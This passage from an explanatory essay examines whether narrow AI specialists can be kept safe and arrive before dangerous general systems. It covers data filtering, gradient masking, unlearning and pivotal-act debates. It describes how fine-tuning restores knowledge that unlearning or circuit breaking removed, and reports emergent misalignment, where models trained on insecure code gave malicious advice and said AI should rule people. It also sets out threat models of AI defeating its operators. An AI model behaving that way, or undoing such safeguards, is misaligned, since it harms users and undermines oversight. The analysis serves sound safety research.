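Filtering the training data avoids this difficulty, because the network never learns the unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used filtering to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The strict version of their filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. A milder version passed some of these documents to a second program, which checked whether they were really about the dangerous material.

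The models had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. O'Brien and colleagues tested them with a standard set of multiple-choice questions. They had found that anyone could score 46 per cent on it by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

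O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. That is only about 0.06 per cent of the original training. Anyone able to run 10,000 steps could probably run more, though good training material on a dangerous subject may be hard to collect.

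The filtered models had a more basic weakness, because the filter had removed facts but not the ability to read new ones and apply them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models could use it about as well as one would expect of an ordinary model.

Filtering can also separate closely related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine and keep biology. They had a program mark the medical words and phrases in each document instead of discarding the whole document, so that the model could still learn from the rest.

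The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After the most thorough filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and told one user that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Filtering made it slightly worse at biology but did not affect its performance in other sciences.

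### Knowledge in a removable part

A filter has to find nearly all the unwanted material. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, trains one part of a network to hold the unwanted knowledge and then deletes that part. It is meant to cope better than filtering when some of the unwanted material goes undetected.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, improved this method with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small share of each layer for the unwanted subject. When the network trains on a text labelled as biology, only the reserved part changes. The developers switch that part off for some of the other texts, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

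The experiment tested this method on a network with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the network contained less knowledge of biology than networks trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

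The method worked better than filtering partly because the reserved part tends to absorb unlabelled biology too. Once that part starts to specialise in a subject, it responds most strongly to other texts on the same subject, and so learns most from them. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary one trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

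*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), a collaboration with Anthropic, describes a larger test. The models have four removable parts, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each part can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 different models. Removing a part worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the knowledge was hard to restore.

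Roland and colleagues tested models with between 50 million and 5 billion adjustable numbers. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed subject. This is encouraging for using the method on much bigger systems, but the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. Passive safety requires more than making a model weaker than it might have been. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

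### How quickly removed knowledge comes back

Unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a trained network. One widely used method, RMU, trains the network so that its internal activity becomes meaningless when it processes text on the unwanted subject but stays the same on other text. This takes much less computation than training a new model. However, the knowledge often seems to remain in the network, and a little further training makes it usable again.

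Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text it took to bring each of their networks back to the level of one that had never lost the subject:

| Method | Training steps | Tokens of biology |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

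Rathi and Radford found a similar gap with medicine. Their largest model needed 13 times as much retraining to regain medical knowledge after the most thorough filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method, and the gap grew with model size. Roland and colleagues tested another unlearning method and found that the removed knowledge also returned almost completely.

An attacker may not even need text on the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which also scrambles a network's internal activity on harmful material. It soon stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. These comparisons all come from people developing alternatives to unlearning, who had less reason to make unlearning work as well as possible, but the results agree closely.

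Researchers have long suspected that unlearning is hard because networks use the same internal structure for different subjects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this with six networks of the same size, all trained on the same Wikipedia articles. The share of training that used selective gradient masking ranged from none to all, and the reserved part was not deleted afterwards. The larger that share, the more separately the network represented biology and other subjects.

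They then applied three unlearning methods to every network. For the same loss of biology knowledge, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the most separated networks as in the most entangled one. The third did about three-quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error. The masking may also have changed the networks in other ways, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of entanglement.

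Even so, Wybitul and colleagues could vary the entanglement, and that matters for the inseparability claim. They used the same subjects and articles each time, so how entangled biology was with everything else depended partly on a choice the developers made during training.

### Removing planning is harder than removing virology

All these methods remove a subject. A person can usually tell whether a document is about virology, and most documents aren't. Planning is harder to filter out because it appears in many kinds of documents, including recipes, mathematical proofs and reports of football matches. Nearly everything people write also reveals something about how people think. A filter that removed all traces of planning and human thinking would have to discard most human writing. The STEM AI proposal would do roughly that by training only on abstract scientific problems.

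Another problem with confining planning to a removable part of the network is that the rest may learn to plan too. Suppose developers sent every text about strategy or deception to the removable part. The rest of the network would still learn from texts about chemistry, and if designing an experiment takes planning, it would learn to plan from those. Deleting the removable part would then remove knowledge of military history and office politics but leave the ability to plan, which is what Yudkowsky worries about. To prevent this, developers would also have to stop the network from learning to plan in chemistry, which would make it worse at chemistry.

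An understanding of people should be easier to separate from knowledge of chemistry, at least in a network trained only on measurements and simulations. A network trained on scientific papers would have to predict what people wrote, so it might learn about people as well.

Filtering training data has been less successful against tendencies such as rudeness than against precise facts, such as how to modify a certain virus. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because such facts appear in only a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a model can pick up rudeness from almost any part of the data. They don't apply this hypothesis to planning, but planning is also spread throughout the data, like rudeness.

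None of these experiments tested how much scientific skill remains after removing planning or the understanding of people. Roland and colleagues came closest by removing knowledge of cybersecurity, since hacking is one of the skills an AI might use to escape. But they measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into a computer. Shilov and colleagues say their networks were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. So there is good evidence that developers can keep a small model ignorant of a dangerous subject, but little evidence about whether they could build an AI that is brilliant at chemistry and unable to scheme.

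The test in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts also strengthens the worry that an AI kept ignorant of people could learn about them from its supervisors.

### Bad behaviour can spread without new abilities

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case in which narrow training had broad effects. They trained language models to write code with security flaws and not to mention the flaws to the user. Some of the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should rule over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

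Training the models to write bad code changed what they were inclined to do, but did not change their abilities in any obvious way. They could already have written malicious advice, since their training data contained plenty of it, and learning to write bad code didn't teach them how to manipulate anyone. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate that whatever a network learns in one place will spread to others, which would make it impossible to train a narrow system. The result is a problem for people who rely on an AI's good behaviour, but it matters less for passive safety.

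*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well it would behave on that question afterwards. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the questions it had practised and on unrelated ones. This suggests that how the bad behaviour spreads depends partly on what the model had already learned.

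A network trained only on molecules would have no such tendencies to bring out. But a developer who gave a general model extra training in chemistry would need to check that its behaviour hadn't changed in other areas.

### What this means for red and blue cars

Results from unlearning fit Yudkowsky's claim that an AI trained only on red cars would be at most one small change away from driving blue ones. A network that seemed to have lost its knowledge of biology regained it after only 50 training steps.

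Skill does not always carry over between subjects as easily as it does between driving cars of different colours. If it did, filtering a subject out of the training data would have achieved very little. But Rathi and Radford's model learned biology, which is about as close to medicine as a subject can be, and was still very poor at medicine. The models in *Deep Ignorance* also needed much more than one small change to gain the knowledge they lacked.

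Yudkowsky could reply that these experiments removed facts, while his argument is about a general method of finding plans. The filtered models kept whatever general methods they had. A driver needs no new facts to drive a blue car, but even a very clever biologist has to look up the dose of a drug or test it. The reply is fair, but it also means that an AI with such a method would need information about people before it could use the method against them, and developers have some control over whether it gets that information.

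Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a language model's generality comes from many separate skills or from a single algorithm, the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. They trained networks on the same puzzles in the same way, but could cleanly separate two skills in only some of them.

Yudkowsky expected useful and dangerous skills not to separate *by default*, and the experiments with biology support this, since ordinary training left biology more entangled with the rest of the network's knowledge. But the experiments also suggest that changing the default can take little extra computing power. If the method that separated biology also worked for manipulation, a careful developer might need only a few per cent more.

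## Would a safe specialist arrive before a dangerous generalist?

A developer who knew how to keep an AI ignorant of people would still be racing developers who didn't bother. Suppose a specialist able to perform a pivotal act is ready after s years, its owners need another d years to put its work to use, and somebody builds a general system able to kill everyone after g years. The specialist is in time only if

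s + d < g.

With invented figures of 4, 3 and 6 years, the careful developer builds the specialist successfully and is still a year too late.

### Yudkowsky's timetable

In his 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between AI at roughly human level and a system that would destroy the world if somebody turned it up, meaning ran the same program through more rounds of computation on more chips. GPT-3 could not be turned up this way, but MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, could, because more computing power let it search further ahead. Yudkowsky thought the AI that kills everyone would probably resemble MuZero in this respect. Developers can now turn up language models too, in a sense, by letting them reason for longer before they answer.

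He also said it wouldn't surprise him if the world ended before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. In the scenarios he thought more likely than not, AI companies could build a prototype if they spent time on it, but questions about its safety would delay it until something far more dangerous had arrived. He allowed that a limited AI might master driving well before then. The example shows how d can be long even when the specialist works. A machine that scans brains or releases nanomachines would raise more questions than a car.

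Yudkowsky thinks an AI that became superhuman at proving theorems might be relatively slow to generalise to taking over the world. He is more worried about profitable tasks, and about every task he can think of that would save the world. If he is right, companies have the strongest reasons to work on the skills that generalise fastest.

He does see some use for narrowness. He expected that if people ever found an alignment method that worked in practice, the first one would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need. But that AI would still be extremely powerful, and the rest of the method would have to keep it safe when it thought about the dangerous topics it did need.

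### Research before conquest

Paul Christiano disputed this picture in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He expects that by the time any AI can decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically accelerated research. He considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, showing convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat, and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively.

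Christiano replies that the systems that accelerate research could be quite general rather than specialized, as long as they become useful before they can defeat everybody. This had happened to some extent by the autumn of 2026, when general models were contributing to mathematics and biology and none had overpowered humanity. But OpenAI had also given one of those models its highest rating for hacking ability, so the useful and dangerous periods may overlap.

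Faster research also brings the dangerous systems closer. Suppose AI halves the time for any work done on a computer but can't speed up laboratory work or government decisions. In the example above, the specialist is ready after two years instead of four, its owners still need three years to use its work, and the dangerous system arrives after three years instead of six. The careful developer is now two years late instead of one. For the specialist to benefit, the speed-up would have to help it more than its rivals, or the early results would have to persuade people to delay the rivals, as in Christiano's second suggestion of showing people the threat.

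### When general models overtake specialists

Programming contests are a well-documented case. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed strategy. The system, called o1-ioi, split each problem into the parts that earned points and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It then grouped the programs by how they behaved on test inputs and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, which placed it near the middle of the human field. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

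OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without any strategy designed for the contest. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 scored about 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. In training, o3 had learned some ways to check its solutions, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing the output with that of a faster one. The hand-made strategy had helped o1-ioi a great deal, but a few months of general progress made it unnecessary.

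There were similar results in medicine and finance. In 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. With careful prompting but no extra medical training, it scored 90.2 per cent, compared with 86.5 for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model trained specially for medicine. In finance, Li and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's language model, whose training text was about half financial. GPT-4 was much better at answering chains of questions about company reports, although specialised models were still better at picking out names in financial text.

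Developers have long since replaced the models in those comparisons. A more recent medical system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO (2025), coordinates general models instead of using a network trained only on medicine. Using o3, it correctly diagnosed 85.5 per cent of a set of difficult published cases. Experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent, but they had to work without books, colleagues or internet searches.

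These contests are weak evidence about specialists like AlphaFold. Both o1-ioi and Med-PaLM 2 were general models with extra training, so the comparisons mainly show that a new general model can outperform a specialized version of the previous one. A network like AlphaFold learns from protein structures, a different kind of data. In 2026, specialists still led at predicting complete protein structures, and general models still relied on them to generate new protein shapes.

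In closed domains, specialists have usually come first. Specialized programs mastered chess, Go and most of protein folding before any general model was much good at them. But their lead can be short. In mathematics, general models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year after AlphaProof narrowly missed it. A one-year lead helps with a pivotal act only if d is less than a year.

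### Tools that become parts of agents

Even a specialist that arrives first may not stay separate from more general systems. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. One reason he gives is economic. Like Carlsmith, he expects companies to stop having people approve a system's every step because this slows it down, which matters most in fields like financial trading.

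His other reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. An AI that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing time, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. If he is right, keeping an AI passive makes it less skilled as well as less convenient.

The pressure applies to the whole product, however, so companies can respond to it without changing the specialist. AlphaFold 2 still only predicts protein structures, but someone can put it inside a larger system that selects which structures to predict.

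Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes a similar test with other specialists in August 2026, in which two of its general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed small proteins meant to stick to 15 targets. They produced at least one working design for 14 of them. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs with usable results, about 27 per cent, showed signs of binding. All 90 designs for one target failed, and the computer scores had given little sign that they would.

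Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude relied on specialist programs to calculate the proteins, and that protein designers already use these programs every day. RFdiffusion3 generates shapes, ProteinMPNN chooses amino acids to fit them, and ESMFold predicts whether the result will fold as intended. Specialists had also written Claude about 30,000 tokens of instructions explaining which programs to use, how they fail and which scores to trust. People chose the targets and ordered the laboratory tests, but made none of the decisions within each design campaign.

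This arrangement somewhat supports the view that the abilities can be separated. The specialist programs did the work that requires detailed knowledge of proteins, and human designers could have managed them. Nobody tested human experts with the same tools, targets and budget, so it is unclear whether Claude managed the programs any better than they would have. In Horsman's view, Claude mainly offered a way for people who aren't protein designers to use the tools.

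A general model could make an otherwise harmless pivotal specialist dangerous. Suppose a nanotechnology program is excellent at its task but has almost no ability to defeat its operators, while a general model is fairly good at defeating people but very bad at nanotechnology. If the model can run the program, the pair has both abilities. The program's makers might never connect the two, but a thief or a customer could. A specialist that was passively safe on its own would therefore need the sort of protection that people give to weapons.

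### Who found the enzyme system?

The abilities were harder to tell apart in a discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company said Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. Its DNA contains a short sequence that repeats at regular intervals, and Claude found a similar pattern in viruses that infect bacteria.

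About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look. The copies decided which leads to follow, while people wrote the initial instructions and did all the experiments.

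SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes the crucial step in more detail. The instructions were to look for unknown genes next to the enzymes and didn't mention repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just before an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the DNA as a long string of letters and noticed that a short sequence kept repeating. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared the pattern with known systems.

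The resemblance to CRISPR is limited. The gaps are several times longer, and the genes that normally accompany CRISPR are missing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic therefore claims only that Claude was the first to recognise the wider system. Nobody yet knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who was not involved, calls the results interesting but preliminary.

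A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, says his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

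Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. His results were unpublished, so both sides could be telling the truth.

If Anthropic's account is right, a general model noticed something that nobody had asked it to look for. That is closer than anything a protein-folding model does to the imaginative reasoning that Yudkowsky thinks nanoengineering requires. If Claude had somehow learned of the pattern from Mestre's drafts, people would deserve credit for the most original step, and Claude's part would look more like a very fast search.

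On either account, a narrow program could have done part of the work. Software for finding such repeats has existed since the 2000s, but someone had to think to run it on that stretch of DNA. Mestre's group apparently did so without a superhuman AI, though he had been using Claude for the last three of those years. The discovery came from the kind of general model that a safe specialist is supposed to replace. It therefore shows that general models can direct some research, but not that only a general model could have made the discovery.

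### Policies that rely on narrow AI

Some people propose keeping narrow AI and restricting or avoiding general AI. These proposals can succeed even if no weak pivotal act exists, provided something other than the narrow AI stops the dangerous projects. In terms of the earlier inequality, their proponents are trying to increase g.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would set hard limits on the computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI, and enforce them partly through features built into the chips. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. More limited systems would get some protection from this liability. Only a handful of companies make the specialised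 chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the rules.

In this plan, governments perform the pivotal act, and the narrow systems only have to be useful. Aguirre expects these systems to advance medicine and science and to help people govern more powerful AI. If he is too optimistic, the limits would still work, but voters and companies would have more reason to abandon them.

Aguirre's "Tool AI" need not be passively safe, because it only has to avoid combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A highly intelligent, general system with little autonomy might count as a tool and still know enough to defeat its operators if it tried. Branwen's argument applies most strongly to this kind of tool, since a short extra program might be enough to make it an agent, as with Scientist AI. Aguirre's legal penalties would have to outweigh the profit from adding that program.

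Microsoft AI has instead made a voluntary commitment. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company would build very advanced AI that concentrates on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, tends to be specific to one domain and has limited autonomy. These systems also only have to be useful. But the commitment applies only to Microsoft, so it offers no protection from a rival's general system unless governments or the other companies do more.

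These systems probably wouldn't be narrow in ability either. Suleyman presented the medical system MAI-DxO as progress towards this goal, but it gets its skill from general models. Its use is specialised, but the models inside it can still write software or discuss politics. Another of his examples is an AI companion for everyone, which would need to understand people very well.

MIRI's proposal relies least on narrow AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty its researchers published in 2025, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². An international body could make exceptions in fields it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such systems to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. The states that sign the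 treaty would have to do that, and people could keep benefiting from the narrow systems in the meantime.

A limit on computing power doesn't measure how narrow a system is. AlphaFold 2 needed roughly 3 × 10²¹ calculations, which is below even the treaty's threshold for monitoring. But ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴, slightly more than the treaty would permit. Its makers would have needed an exception, and officials would have had to judge whether a model trained on proteins was harmless. They couldn't have concluded that from its narrowness alone, since people can misuse narrow biological models too.
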